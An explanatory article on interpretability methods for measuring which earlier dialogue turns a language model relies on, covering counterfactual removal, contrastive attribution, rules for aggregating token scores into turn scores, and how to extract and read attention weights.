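# Attention and salience over dialogue context as measures of what language models rely on

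## What it means for a model to rely on an earlier turn

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. Researchers use these models to study conversation by giving them the dialogue so far and checking which next turn they make most probable. A turn is everything one participant says before another speaks. Some earlier turns affect the probabilities a great deal and others hardly at all. Researchers commonly estimate this influence in two ways. They can read the model's attention weights, which are numbers inside the network that set how much the representation of one word draws on another. They can also compute salience scores, which estimate how strongly each piece of the input influences a chosen output. Both methods produce a number for each word or turn, but judging whether that number measures reliance requires a definition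 of what it means for a model to rely on a turn.

For example, two friends, A and B, have a seven-turn conversation. A says "I've stopped eating meat" (turn 1). B asks "Since when?" (turn 2), and A answers "Since January" (turn 3). B says "We're grilling on Saturday, will you come?" (turn 4). A asks "What's on the grill?" (turn 5), B replies "Mostly steak" (turn 6), and A says "I'll eat before I come" (turn 7).

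Turn 7 makes little sense on its own. Turn 4 supplies the event A is coming to, turn 6 supplies the food, and turn 1 explains why that food is a problem. Turn 1 is the furthest away and matters most. Without it, B could guess that A dislikes steak, is on a budget, or wants to avoid the queue at the grill, but nothing in the conversation would establish the real reason.

A simple way to measure whether a model has understood turn 7 is to compare the probabilities it gives to two candidates for B's next turn, "Right, you don't eat meat" and "Right, you don't like crowds". Both are natural English and acknowledge A's plan, but only the first fits turn 1. A model passes this narrow test if it gives the first a higher probability.

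Developers want to know which turns influenced such a choice because models often get it wrong. *Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese-language test of long conversations, describes a user who mentions owning a cat and, more than 40 turns later, asks for flower recommendations. Lilies are toxic to cats, and a model that overlooks the early remark may recommend them. GPT-5.5, the best of the 22 model configurations tested, met every requirement in only 41.1% of its responses. People who oversee automated agents also need to check what an agent's claims are based on. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) describes an airline agent that promises a full insurance refund in turn 28. The promise depends on a health reason the customer gave in turn 23 and on a database record from turn 9. Psycholinguists want to compare which parts of a conversation models and people use.

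### From a conversation to probabilities

A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, takes in a conversation as one long sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. A formatting rule called a chat template marks the boundaries between speakers within that sequence. Designers have some freedom in writing the template, and the *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of language models, lists the representation of speakers, the prefixes and the separators among the choices to make. Many models reserve special tokens for these boundaries, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists one that opens a user's turn and another that opens the assistant's. For a conversation between friends A and B, a researcher can assign B the assistant's role or write the names into the text.

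A model relies on the labels that show who said each turn, as well as on the words. If turn 1 were labelled as B's, with the same words, "Right, you don't eat meat" would be the wrong thing for B to say to A. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) pasted exact copies of wrong claims from a model's own reasoning into the prompt under various labels, and counted how often the model explicitly rejected the error. For Llama-3.3-70B on arithmetic problems, a copy labelled as a calculator's output raised that rate by 3 percentage points over a prompt with no copy. The same copy raised it by 60 points in a user message and by 87 in a block of system memory. A method that scores only the words can therefore miss part of what the model relies on. However, each figure comes from just 30 problems, and the label made little difference for some other models.

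A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers that add to it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, describes two kinds of addition in a standard layer. The first comes from attention heads, parallel units that move information between positions. To update a token, a head gives each available token a weight between 0 and 1, with the weights summing to 1, and adds a mixture of information from those tokens in these proportions. The second comes from a small network that transforms the vector at each position separately.

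A model that generates text from left to right computes each token's vectors only from that token and those before it. The vectors of turn 1 therefore cannot change when turn 6 arrives, but the vectors of turn 6 can include information from turn 1. By the upper layers, the vector at "steak" may already contain some information about A's diet. Information from turn 1 can reach the end of the conversation directly or through the tokens in between.

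At the last position the model turns the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the preceding ones in place, as Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, write it out. The model's preference between the two replies is then a difference of logarithms:

preference = log P("Right, you don't eat meat" | dialogue) − log P("Right, you don't like crowds" | dialogue)

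Both replies open with "Right, you don't", so the probabilities of those words cancel and the difference depends only on "eat meat" and "like crowds". A positive difference means the correct reply is more probable, but it does not by itself show that the model used turn 1, since "eat meat" might simply be the more likely phrase in a conversation about steak.

### Reliance as a counterfactual

A model's reliance on a part of the context is how much its output would change if that part were absent or different. In the example, we measure this by computing the preference with the full dialogue and again without turn 1, then taking the difference. Suppose, with invented figures, that the correct reply is 60 times as probable as the wrong one given all seven turns, and 6 times as probable without turn 1. The model still picks the correct reply, but removing turn 1 reduces the ratio by a factor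 of ten. The model's reliance on turn 1 for this choice is therefore 2.3 on the natural-log scale.

Deleting a turn and replacing it are two different counterfactuals, and they may not give the same answer. Deleting turn 1 leaves B's "Since when?" with nothing to refer to. Replacing it with "I've stopped smoking" keeps turns 2 and 3 coherent and removes only the fact about meat. The result also depends on which competing reply is used for comparison. If it were "Right, you don't eat fish", turn 6 might matter much more.

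*Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) uses a yes-or-no version. It counts a piece of information as influential if the model gives the answer the information points to, and gives that answer at most once in four further attempts without the information. The information is non-influential if the model gives that answer at least three times in four without it. Under this rule, turn 1 in the invented example would most likely be non-influential, because the model usually gives the correct reply anyway. Zhou and colleagues accept that information does not count if it reinforces an answer the model would have given regardless. The rule makes sense for a user who wants to know whether an answer is independent of their own suggestion, but it is too coarse for comparing seven turns with one another, where most of the differences are of degree.

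Even the graded measure can miss reliance on a turn. Steak on the grill and a guest who eats beforehand already hint at somebody who avoids meat. A model might therefore use turn 1 heavily in its computation and still score about the same when turn 1 is removed, because turns 6 and 7 lead to the same reply. Barez and colleagues warn that removing information from a model's internal states can likewise leave its behaviour intact, because the model may have a duplicate of the information or an alternative route to the same behaviour. A large change is good evidence of reliance, but a small one shows only that the output could do without the turn, not that the turn played no part.

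### Attention, stored information and self-reports

The word "attention" can cause confusion because it means different things in psychology and in transformers. *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning* (Lindsay, 2020) describes attention in general as the flexible control of limited computational resources, and the psychological research it reviews concerns things like alertness and where people direct their eyes. In a transformer, an attention weight is a mixing proportion in one head of one layer. A transformer has many heads, and a large weight on a word such as "meat" in one of them does not show what information that head passed on or whether later layers used it.

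Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, tested attention in cases where they knew which text the model had used. They gave models passages that contradicted what the models had learned in training, such as one that moves the headquarters of a Welsh football club to Ankara. A model that answers "Ankara" must have taken it from the passage. Across five models, attention weights and a widely used gradient method were poor at identifying the source of the answer in most set-ups. When there were two competing passages, attention also tended to favour the earlier one. The prompts were short question-answering tasks, not conversations, but a bias towards one end of the input would be a serious problem in a dialogue whose decisive turn comes first.

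A model's internal states can contain information that the model does not rely on. Researchers test for content with a probe, a simple classifier that tries to recover some property from the model's vectors, but a successful probe does not show that the model uses that property. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested this in BERT, an early transformer. A probe could tell whether a word began a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always guessing the more common answer. Yet when the researchers erased that information from the vectors, BERT's accuracy at predicting words stayed at 94%. Erasing fine-grained parts of speech, which a probe could also recover, lowered it to 12%, while erasing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 56%. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers, so the result shows only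 that it made little use of them at the stage tested.

The closest evidence on dialogue comes from *Lost with a Map* (Dokme and Heck, 2026), which studied eight models on conversations in which a user states requirements and the model has to turn them into a database query. Probes recovered the exact value a user had asked for with at least 96% accuracy from the place where the user mentioned it, but with only 18 to 31% accuracy from the last position before the model acted, three turns later. Blocking later positions from attending to the original mention reduced the share of correct values from 47–61% to 20–24%, while blocking equally long stretches elsewhere changed almost nothing. Replacing the stored content of the mention with that of a rival value shifted the log-probability difference between the two values by 6.6 to 14.2 units and changed its sign in every model. This difference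 is the same kind of quantity as the preference between "eat meat" and "like crowds". If the logarithms are natural, even the smallest of those shifts multiplies the odds by about 700.

So the models did rely on the early mention, even when they should not have. After a user had changed their mind, masking the outdated mention still lowered the relative support for the old value by 6.3 units on average, compared with 14.7 when the value was current. In other cases, information was present in the model but had no effect on its query. One model, Qwen-7B, left 687 requirements out of its queries. For 197 of them, its internal states marked the requirement as active, and it did not favour a wrong value when prompted for a value.

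The third confusion is to treat the model's own explanation as evidence of what it relied on. A model asked why it chose its reply might write "because you stopped eating meat" whether or not turn 1 changed its choice. Zhou and colleagues compared such statements with the effect of removing a user's suggestion from the prompt. Nine of eleven frontier models credited the suggestion in only 1 to 31% of the cases where it had determined the answer. GPT-5 mini credited it in 71% of those cases, but also in 65% of the cases where it had made no difference, so its acknowledgement is almost no evidence that the suggestion mattered.

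Models that write out their reasoning before answering report what influenced them somewhat more reliably in the reasoning than in the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced one of 12 such models. In 55.4% of them, the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer, and in 11.8% it acknowledged the hint in neither. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on the results of removal, which raised the accuracy of the models' statements to between 0.85 and 0.90, where guessing scores 0.5. Without such training, a model's report about its sources still needs checking.

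### Faithful and plausible explanations

A set of scores over the seven turns is an explanation of the model's choice, and it can be good in two largely separate ways. It is faithful if it matches what actually drives the model's output, and plausible if it looks right to people. The distinction, in roughly this form, comes from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, who think that confusing the two is dangerous. They imagine a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the program's actual reasoning. If the explanation is convincing but wrong, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

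Suppose a model ignores turn 1 and picks "Right, you don't eat meat" purely because steak and eating beforehand suggest it. Scores that rank turn 1 highest would be wrong about this model, though almost any reader would think them correct because a person would use turn 1. It would be faithful to rank turn 6 highest, even if that looked like a mistake. Cohen-Wang and colleagues similarly distinguish sources that support a statement from sources that caused the model to produce it, and turn 1 supports the reply whether or not the model used it.

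Jacovi and Goldberg therefore rule out human judgement as a test of faithfulness, since people who could tell by looking would not need the explanation. They also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Every explanation simplifies, so a critic can always find an input on which it fails. It is more useful to ask how far one can trust an explanation for a given model, task or kind of input. Even this is hard to measure, because nobody can observe a model's "true reasons" directly and compare them with the explanation. In the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) points out that researchers have to use stand-ins, each with its own assumptions, and that these can disagree about the same explanation. Removing a turn and measuring the change is one such stand-in, and it suits questions of reliance because it measures what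 the definition describes.

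## Choosing the prediction to explain and the parts of the conversation to score

Two researchers can apply the same method to the same seven turns and disagree about which turn mattered most without either making a mistake. One may have explained a whole reply and the other a single word, or one may have summed the scores of a turn's tokens while the other averaged them. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) argues that scores on a generative model's input have no fixed meaning until the researcher has settled five things: the number to explain, the output it belongs to, what stays fixed, how the model generates text, and which parts of the input can receive a score. The fourth is already settled for a model that writes from left to right, but the researcher still has to choose the other four and decide how to turn token scores into turn scores.

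### A human utterance or the model's own reply

The target can be a turn that a person said. The model reads it, and the researcher records the probability the model gave to each word before seeing it. *Attribution and Alignment* (Molnar, Jumelet and colleagues, 2023) does this with transcripts of spoken conversations. Every model then predicts the same words, so researchers can compare models with one another and with human readers. The drawback is that a model might never produce such a turn itself. In *Inseq*, Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues (2023) present a toolkit that can force a model to produce any given text, and they caution users about texts that differ a lot from what the model would naturally write.

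To investigate a failure, a researcher has to score the reply the model actually generated and keep it fixed while changing the context. If the researcher deletes turn 1 and lets the model answer again, it may write something else, such as "Suit yourself", and the scores for the two replies can't be compared. The usual solution, described in *DeltaTrace* (2026), is to store the response and score the same span of it under the original prompt and a masked one, with the same response words before the span each time. *DeltaTrace* then divides the difference between the two scores among the prompt tokens, giving each a positive or negative share.

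Much of any reply depends little on the conversation. In "Right, you don't eat meat", the word "you" would be likely after almost any context, so including it adds noise. Some researchers still score the whole reply by summing the log-probabilities of its tokens, as *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) does. *KnowMT-Bench* (2025), a test of long answers in multi-turn dialogue, averages over tokens instead, so that longer answers don't count for more, and reports results only for the answer tokens that express the useful statement.

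Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues (2023) point out in *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation* that choosing those words by hand confines a study to patterns the researcher already expected. They instead compute the probability of every generated word with and without the preceding sentences, and keep the words whose probability changes most. In one of their examples, a model translates into French a question about whether some people are at the hotel. It uses the feminine "elles" when it has the earlier sentences and the masculine "ils" when it does not, so the pronoun is the word to explain. This is a sensible way to find targets, but it selects words because they depend on context, so their scores do not measure how much the model relies on context in general.

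### Why a contrast isolates an interpretation

The third kind of target is a preference for one continuation over another, as in the grill example. Yin and Neubig (2022) introduced this approach for language models in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*. Given the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", GPT-2 continues with "barking". Standard methods for explaining that prediction usually give the highest score to the last word of the prompt, "from". This is correct but unhelpful, because "from" explains the "-ing" ending, which "crying" and "walking" share. When Yin and Neubig asked why the model predicted "barking" instead of "crying", "dog" scored highest. When the alternative was "walking", "stop" scored highest.

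A language model has to get grammar, topic and tone right in a single choice of word, and the raw probability of that word mixes the evidence for all of them. A contrast subtracts whatever the target shares with the alternative, which Yin and Neubig call the foil. In the version that erases one input word at a time, the two scores are

raw score = q(target | context) − q(target | context without the word)

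contrastive score = raw score for the target − raw score for the foil

where q is the model's output for the target or foil, such as its log-probability. Take "eat" as the target and "like" as the foil, with invented numbers. The word "don't" earlier in the reply raises the log-probability of "eat" by 2.0, but it raises that of "like" by 2.0 as well, since either verb can follow it. The word "meat" in turn 1 raises "eat" by 1.2 and lowers "like" by 0.4. On raw scores "don't" wins by 2.0 to 1.2. On contrastive scores "meat" has 1.6 and "don't" has zero, which is the answer we want if the question is how the model understood A.

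Yin and Neubig tested this on pairs of English sentences where changing one word makes the grammar wrong, such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself". In this pair, "Katherine" is the evidence that determines the correct word. For GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, contrastive scores generally matched such evidence better than ordinary scores, which did not always do better than random numbers. The advantage mostly grew with the distance between the evidence and the target. That is encouraging for dialogue, although these distances lie within one sentence. The test checks whether scores agree with a grammar rule, so it measures plausibility more directly than faithfulness.

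In a second experiment, ten graduate students guessed which of two words GPT-2 had preferred. They were right 61.4% of the time with no explanation, 64.0% with one gradient method, and 65.6% with its contrastive version. With erasure they were right 63.1% of the time, and with contrastive erasure 64.6%. The contrastive explanations therefore made the students slightly more accurate, by about 1.5 percentage points for each method.

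However, contrastive and ordinary explanations largely agreed in *Rather a Nurse than a Physician* (Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2023), which compared them on four text-classification datasets using three models in three sizes each. They also matched human explanations equally well. The agreement is probably due to the task. A classifier chooses among a fixed set of labels, and with only two labels, anything that raises the probability of one must lower that of the other, so even an ordinary explanation is already a contrast. A model choosing its next word has tens of thousands of alternatives, most of them ruled out by grammar.

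### Building a fair pair

A contrastive explanation depends on which alternative reply is chosen. If the two replies differ in length, the longer one usually gets a lower probability because more probabilities are multiplied together. If one contains a rare word, the scores will partly reflect that word's rarity. *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (2022), a test of whether models grasp what an indirect answer implies, avoids both problems by comparing two sentences that are identical except for the word "yes" or "no". For the grill conversation, a researcher could add "Will A eat the steak?" and compare "No" with "Yes". These replies are better matched than "eat meat" and "like crowds", but the added question mentions steak and eating, so it may prompt an interpretation that the model would not have reached otherwise.

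A good foil can be hard to find for real failures. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, looked for the first token where a model's response went wrong and an alternative that would have corrected it. In one case, a small model told to avoid commas wrote one where "and" would have worked. They kept a pair only if swapping in the alternative led to a correct response and the model gave the wrong token at least about 2.7 times the probability of the alternative. Only 17% of failures on long agent tasks and 41% on mathematics problems gave a pair that met these conditions. Results from contrasts therefore describe the failures that changing a single token could fix. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not capture errors that build up over several steps.

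The scale of the number being explained also matters, even for a single word. Nguyen explained the same generated tokens using the probability, its logarithm, and the logit, which is the raw number a model computes for each word before converting it to a probability. Within one prediction, all three scales put the candidate words in the same order, but the rankings of prompt tokens they produced had correlations of only 0.47 to 0.62, where 1 means the same order. A single-word contrast removes part of this problem. The log-probability of a word is its logit minus a quantity that is the same for every word in the vocabulary, so that quantity cancels in the difference between two words' log-probabilities. For "eat meat" and "like crowds", it cancels only at the first differing word, because "meat" and "crowds" follow different verbs.

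### When the model's own words become inputs

By the time a model predicts "meat" in "Right, you don't eat meat", it has already produced "Right, you don't eat". Those words are output, but they are now also part of the input, and "eat" is a very strong clue to "meat". Nguyen illustrates the difficulty with a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". Three questions about this translation need three different set-ups:

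- *What helped the model predict "noir" at that moment?* The prompt and "Le chien est" can both receive scores, and much of the credit goes to the French words.
- *Which word of the prompt explains "noir", given the French so far?* "Le chien est" stays in the input but cannot receive a score, and "black" comes first.
- *Which words of the prompt explain the whole translation?* The target is now all four French words, and again only the prompt can receive scores.

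Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for treating an answer to the first question as an answer to the second. Suppose a model invents a fact in a summary, and the scores fall mainly on the summary's own earlier words. The source document may still have played a part, because it helped produce those earlier words and the scores were split between them and the document.

Nguyen measured how large the effect can be, using a gradient method on 120 factual questions that a model answered in up to 16 tokens. The answer's own earlier tokens received 29% of the total absolute score, the user's question 25%, the system prompt 10%, and the chat template 36%. Excluding the generated tokens from scoring also changed the ranking of the prompt tokens, and on average only about half of the top five stayed in the top five. These figures come from one model and very short answers, and the shares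 would be different in a long conversation.

For questions about earlier turns, the third set-up is usually the best choice. It keeps the words of the current reply fixed and treats the reply as a whole, so turn 1 gets credit for "eat" as well as for "meat". The model's own previous turns should also be able to receive scores. If the model plays B, it wrote turns 2, 4 and 6, but these are now part of the conversation like any other turn. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, warn that setting the scores of generated text to zero discards any influence the prompt had through that text.

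### Speaker labels, punctuation and system prompts

Speaker labels should be scored separately from the turns they introduce. Models also rely on the labels, so a high score for "A:" could otherwise be mistaken for evidence that the model relied on what A said. Molnar and colleagues score each label separately, along with the target utterance, whose earlier words help predict its later ones.

Researchers disagree about whether to score punctuation and formatting tokens. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* leaves them out to focus on meaningful words. Tan and colleagues exclude special tokens, such as the marker that opens the text, before rescaling their scores, because these tokens often receive very large values. But *AttnTrace* (2025), which presents a method for finding malicious text in a long input, reports that attention within a passage concentrates on tokens such as full stops, and suggests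 that a model may use them to collect information about the sentence. If so, leaving out full stops would discard some of the evidence. The safest course is to score punctuation and formatting tokens, report those scores separately, and check whether the ranking of turns changes without them.

A system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the first turn, tends to receive a certain share of any score whatever the user asks. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, wrote a system prompt with twelve paragraphs and eight questions, each aimed at one paragraph. With a neutral request, the paragraph on the model's identity received 20.2% of the system prompt's total score, and the one on solving mathematics problems received 6.2%. A multiplication question raised the mathematics paragraph's share by 0.8 points, which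 left it far below the identity paragraph's 20.2%, so the connection was visible only in the change from the neutral request. The targeted paragraph gained in all eight cases, but by no more than 1.8 points. The same correction can be made in a dialogue by scoring the turns for both the real target and a bland one such as "OK", then comparing the scores.

### From tokens to turns

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) allows scoring by token, sentence or paragraph, over all or part of the input. Tokens give the finest detail, but they can split words, and a single token can score high by chance. Sentences suit long turns that contain several statements, only one of which may matter. Turns suit questions about who contributed what, but their boundaries don't always match the content, since a listener's "mm-hm" splits one story into two turns.

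Most methods compute scores for tokens or for even smaller pieces, so a turn score requires a rule for combining them. *Inseq* describes this step as "fundamental but often overlooked". If turn *k* has *n* tokens with scores *a*₁ to *a*ₙ, the three common rules are

sum = *a*₁ + *a*₂ + … + *a*ₙ

mean = sum / *n*

maximum = the largest of *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ

Here they are for three turns of the grill conversation, with invented scores:

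| Turn | Tokens | Sum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, "I've stopped eating meat" | 6 | 0.18 | 0.03 | **0.11** |
| 4, "We're grilling on Saturday, will you come?" | 10 | **0.20** | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 6, "Mostly steak" | 3 | 0.12 | **0.04** | 0.05 |

Each rule ranks a different turn first. Turn 4 has the largest sum because it has the most tokens, though none scores above 0.03. Turn 6 has the largest mean because it is short and contains little besides "steak". Turn 1 has the largest maximum because one token, presumably "meat", scores more than twice as high as any token in the other two turns.

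Summing token scores within each turn suits methods that divide a total among tokens, since the turn scores then add up to the same total. But the sum favours long turns, and positive and negative scores within a turn can cancel out. The mean corrects for length but can overcorrect and favour short turns. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) tested both in a related task, tracing a model's output to documents in its training data. With 12-token decoys added to the collection, the best reported mean-based score found 18% of the relevant documents, while sums found 85 to 99%. Many dialogue turns are as short as those decoys. The mean also dilutes the score of a decisive word in a long turn, which is why *AttnTrace* abandoned it.

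Using the maximum token score in each turn preserves the score of a decisive word, but the result depends on one token, which may be just a comma. The maximum also ignores negative scores, and a longer turn is more likely to contain a high score by chance. Tang and colleagues, who trace claims back through agent conversations, reduce the dependence on a single token by scoring whole sentences and taking the highest sentence score in each turn.

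*AttnTrace* compromises by averaging the scores of the *K* highest-scoring tokens in each passage. This average does not depend directly on length as long as every turn has at least *K* tokens. With *K* = 3 in the example, turn 6 scores 0.04 and turn 4 scores at most 0.03. Turn 1 ranks first because it scores at least 0.046, no matter how its remaining 0.07 is divided among the other five tokens.

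### Scaling and centring

Raw scores can be much larger for one model or conversation than for another. To compare them, Molnar and colleagues sum the token scores for each turn, divide by the largest absolute value, and subtract the mean:

scaled score = turn score / largest absolute turn score

centred score = scaled score − mean of all scaled scores

In the example the largest sum is 0.20, so the scaled scores of turns 1, 4 and 6 are 0.9, 1.0 and 0.6. Their mean is 0.83, and the centred scores are about 0.07, 0.17 and −0.23. Turn 6's negative score means only that it contributed less than the average turn. It doesn't mean that the turn pushed the model away from the target, since its raw contribution was positive.

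That average depends on which parts of the conversation are included. Adding turns 2 and 3, with sums of 0.02 each, lowers the mean of the scaled scores to 0.54 and moves turn 6 from −0.23 to +0.06, though neither turn 6 nor the model has changed. Including or omitting the speaker labels can also flip a sign. Centring distorts ratios too. Turn 4's raw score is 1.1 times that of turn 1, but its centred score is 2.5 times as large. And since scaling sets the largest absolute score to 1 in every conversation, a conversation in which no turn made much difference can look just like one in which several did. Centred scores are useful for comparing the pattern across many dialogues, but statements about a single turn should give its raw score alongside the centred one.

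### Fixing the choices in advance

Three scales for the target, three ways of combining tokens and two treatments of labels already give 18 possible analyses of one conversation. A researcher who tries them all and reports only the one that ranks turn 1 first learns very little. It is better to write down the target, the foil, the scale, the parts that can receive scores and the rule for combining them before looking at any results. If choosing the rule requires experiments, these can use a few dialogues that are excluded from the final analysis. The other rules can then serve as a check, since a ranking that holds under all of them deserves more confidence.

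The plan should also cover any removal test. Under Nguyen's rule, such a test should change only the parts that could receive scores and measure the same quantity that the scores explain. A test that lets the model write a new reply does not check scores computed for the old one.

Turn length and distance from the target need attention even with a good rule, because both tend to go along with whatever the researcher is interested in. Turns with important news may be longer, and related turns are often close together. With many dialogues, a regression can separate these influences to some extent:

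turn score = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × length + *b*₂ × distance + *b*₃ × property of interest + error

The property might be whether the turn states a fact that the reply depends on, and *b*₃ then estimates the property's effect among turns of similar length and distance. Adjusting for distance can remove too much, because people mostly respond to what somebody has just said, and a model that gives more weight to recent turns may be right. It therefore makes sense to report the estimate with and without this adjustment.

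For a single conversation, replacing turn 1 with a sentence of similar length, such as "I've stopped buying records", avoids the problem. If the replacement scores as high as the original sentence about meat, the score reflects the turn's position or length rather than the information about A's diet.

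## Reading attention weights

Attention weights are the cheapest scores to obtain, because the model has to compute them anyway when it reads the conversation. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, define the whole operation in one line:

attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*ₖ) *V*

Suppose the model has written "Right, you don't eat" and is about to predict the next word. One attention head is updating the vector at "eat", the last position. It multiplies that vector by a learned matrix to get a query, which works like a search term. Two more learned matrices turn the vector at each available position into a key and a value. The head compares each key with the query, and the values are the content it can pass on. *Q*, *K* and *V* are the queries, keys and values of all positions stacked into matrices,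 and *d*ₖ is the number of entries in a key.

To keep the arithmetic short, imagine that only three tokens are available: a comma, "steak" from turn 6 and "meat" from turn 1. With invented numbers and keys of 64 entries, the head computes their weights like this:

| Token | Query · key | Divided by √64 | Exponential | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| comma | 14.3 | 1.79 | 6.0 | 0.6 |
| "steak" | 8.8 | 1.10 | 3.0 | 0.3 |
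| "meat" | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The first column of numbers holds the dot product of the query with each key, which is large when the two vectors point the same way. The last two columns show the softmax. The head takes the exponential of each scaled score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, here 10, so that the weights are positive and sum to 1. Dot products tend to grow with the number of entries in the vectors, and without the division by 8 the comma would get 99.6% of the weight. Vaswani and colleagues scale the scores because they suspected that such extreme weights leave almost no gradient to learn from.

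Finally, the head multiplies each value by its weight and adds the results. Another learned matrix converts the sum into an update to the vector at "eat". In a model that generates text from left to right, a mask sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity, which gives them a weight of zero.

### Getting the weights out of a model

Every head has its own query, key and value matrices, so the same two words can get a high score in one head and a low one in another. Vaswani and colleagues used several heads because a single head would have to average different kinds of information. Layers also differ because each one works on the output of the layer below. A conversation of *n* tokens therefore produces one *n* × *n* table of weights for every head in every layer. BERT's base version produces 144 such tables. A 33-billion-parameter coding model from October 2026, listed in Raschka's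 *LLM Architecture Gallery*, has 52 layers with 56 query heads each, so it produces 2,912 tables.

To read attention weights, a researcher runs the dialogue and the fixed reply through the model once and has the software return the weights. This often fails at first because fast implementations of attention never build the full table. They do the same computation in small blocks to save memory, according to *Attention backends*, part of the documentation for Hugging Face's widely used software library. The researcher has to switch to the slower "eager" version, which does build the table. For 10,000 tokens, the 2,912 tables would hold about 290 billion numbers, or some 580 gigabytes at two bytes each, so it makes sense to keep only the rows for the target. The researcher can also save the vectors from a fast run and recompute only those rows. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* does this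 in less than half the time of one normal pass through the model.

The model predicts "meat" from the position of "eat", so the weights for that prediction are in the row for "eat". It is easy to read the row for "meat" instead, but that row shows what the model attended to after reading the word. Some implementations return tables without the mask, so it also helps to check that every row sums to 1 and gives no weight to later tokens.

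### From thousands of tables to one number per turn

Within one head, the weights on a turn's tokens can simply be summed, which gives the share of the head's attention that went to the turn. If the target has several tokens, the researcher averages that share over them:

turn weight in one head = (1 / *T*) × sum over the *T* target tokens of (sum of the weights on the turn's tokens)

Combining the heads is harder. The usual method is to average all of them, which requires no further choices but can hide the heads that matter. Suppose 10 of 1,000 heads give "meat" a weight of 0.8 and the other 990 give it 0.005. Its average is 0.013, so a full stop that gets 0.02 from every head will rank above it. In many models, the first token of the text also gets a large share of the weight whatever it is, which leaves less for everything else. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* found that averaging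 did much worse for Phi-3.5-mini than for Llama-3.1-8B, so it may work for one model and not another.

Selecting heads avoids the dilution. In the same paper, Phi-3.5-mini answered a question about a kicker's shortest field goal in a football report. One head in layer 19 put its weight on "27", "21" and "25", the lengths of the three kicks, while heads in layers 6 and 25 concentrated on seemingly unrelated words. Some heads also specialise in the structure of a dialogue. But with thousands of heads, it is easy to find one that supports any given explanation. If each of 2,912 heads gave its highest weight to one of seven turns at random, about 416 would give it to turn 1. Researchers should therefore use separate dialogues to choose heads, as with the rule for combining tokens, ideally dialogues where they have changed a turn and know that the reply depends on it.

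A third approach is to learn a coefficient for each head from the results of removal tests, as *Learning to Attribute with Attention* does. Of the three, averaging is the least trustworthy for an untested model. It is still a useful baseline, mainly because nobody can tune it to get the result they want.

### Why a weight is not yet a contribution

In the example, the comma has the largest weight. But the head adds up weighted vectors, and a large share of a tiny vector is still tiny. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, rewrite the head's output to make this visible:

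output = *α*₁ *f*(*x*₁) + *α*₂ *f*(*x*₂) + … + *α*ₙ *f*(*x*ₙ)

Here *α* is the attention weight and *f*(*x*) is the token's value vector after the output matrix has transformed it. They propose to score each token by the length, or norm, of *α f*(*x*). If the three transformed vectors have lengths of 0.1, 1 and 2, the ranking changes:

| Token | Weight | Length of vector | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
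| comma | **0.6** | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| "steak" | 0.3 | 1 | **0.30** |
| "meat" | 0.1 | 2 | 0.20 |

The comma falls from first place to last, and "meat" now contributes more than three times as much as the comma despite having a sixth of its attention weight.

Earlier researchers had found that many of BERT's heads give very large weights to [SEP], a token that marks the end of a passage, although changing those weights hardly affected the model's predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues ran 992 Wikipedia excerpts through BERT and found that heavily weighted [SEP] tokens tend to have short vectors, with a rank correlation of −0.69 between weight and length. The short vectors largely cancel out the large weights. A head seems to put its weight on [SEP] when it has no information to collect from other tokens. Commas and full stops showed the same pattern more weakly (−0.25), and ordinary words showed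 almost no relation (−0.06). BERT also discounts common words through shorter vectors rather than lower weights.

I expect this correction to matter a good deal for a dialogue full of speaker labels and punctuation, and it takes little extra work once the weights are available.

A vector's length ignores its direction. If the vectors from "steak" and "meat", with lengths of 0.30 and 0.20, pointed in opposite directions, their combined length would be only 0.10. Neither the weight nor the length depends on which continuation the researcher wants to explain. After "Right, you don't", the model predicts both "eat" and "like" from the same row of weights, so attention cannot separate the evidence for each reply, whereas a contrastive score can.

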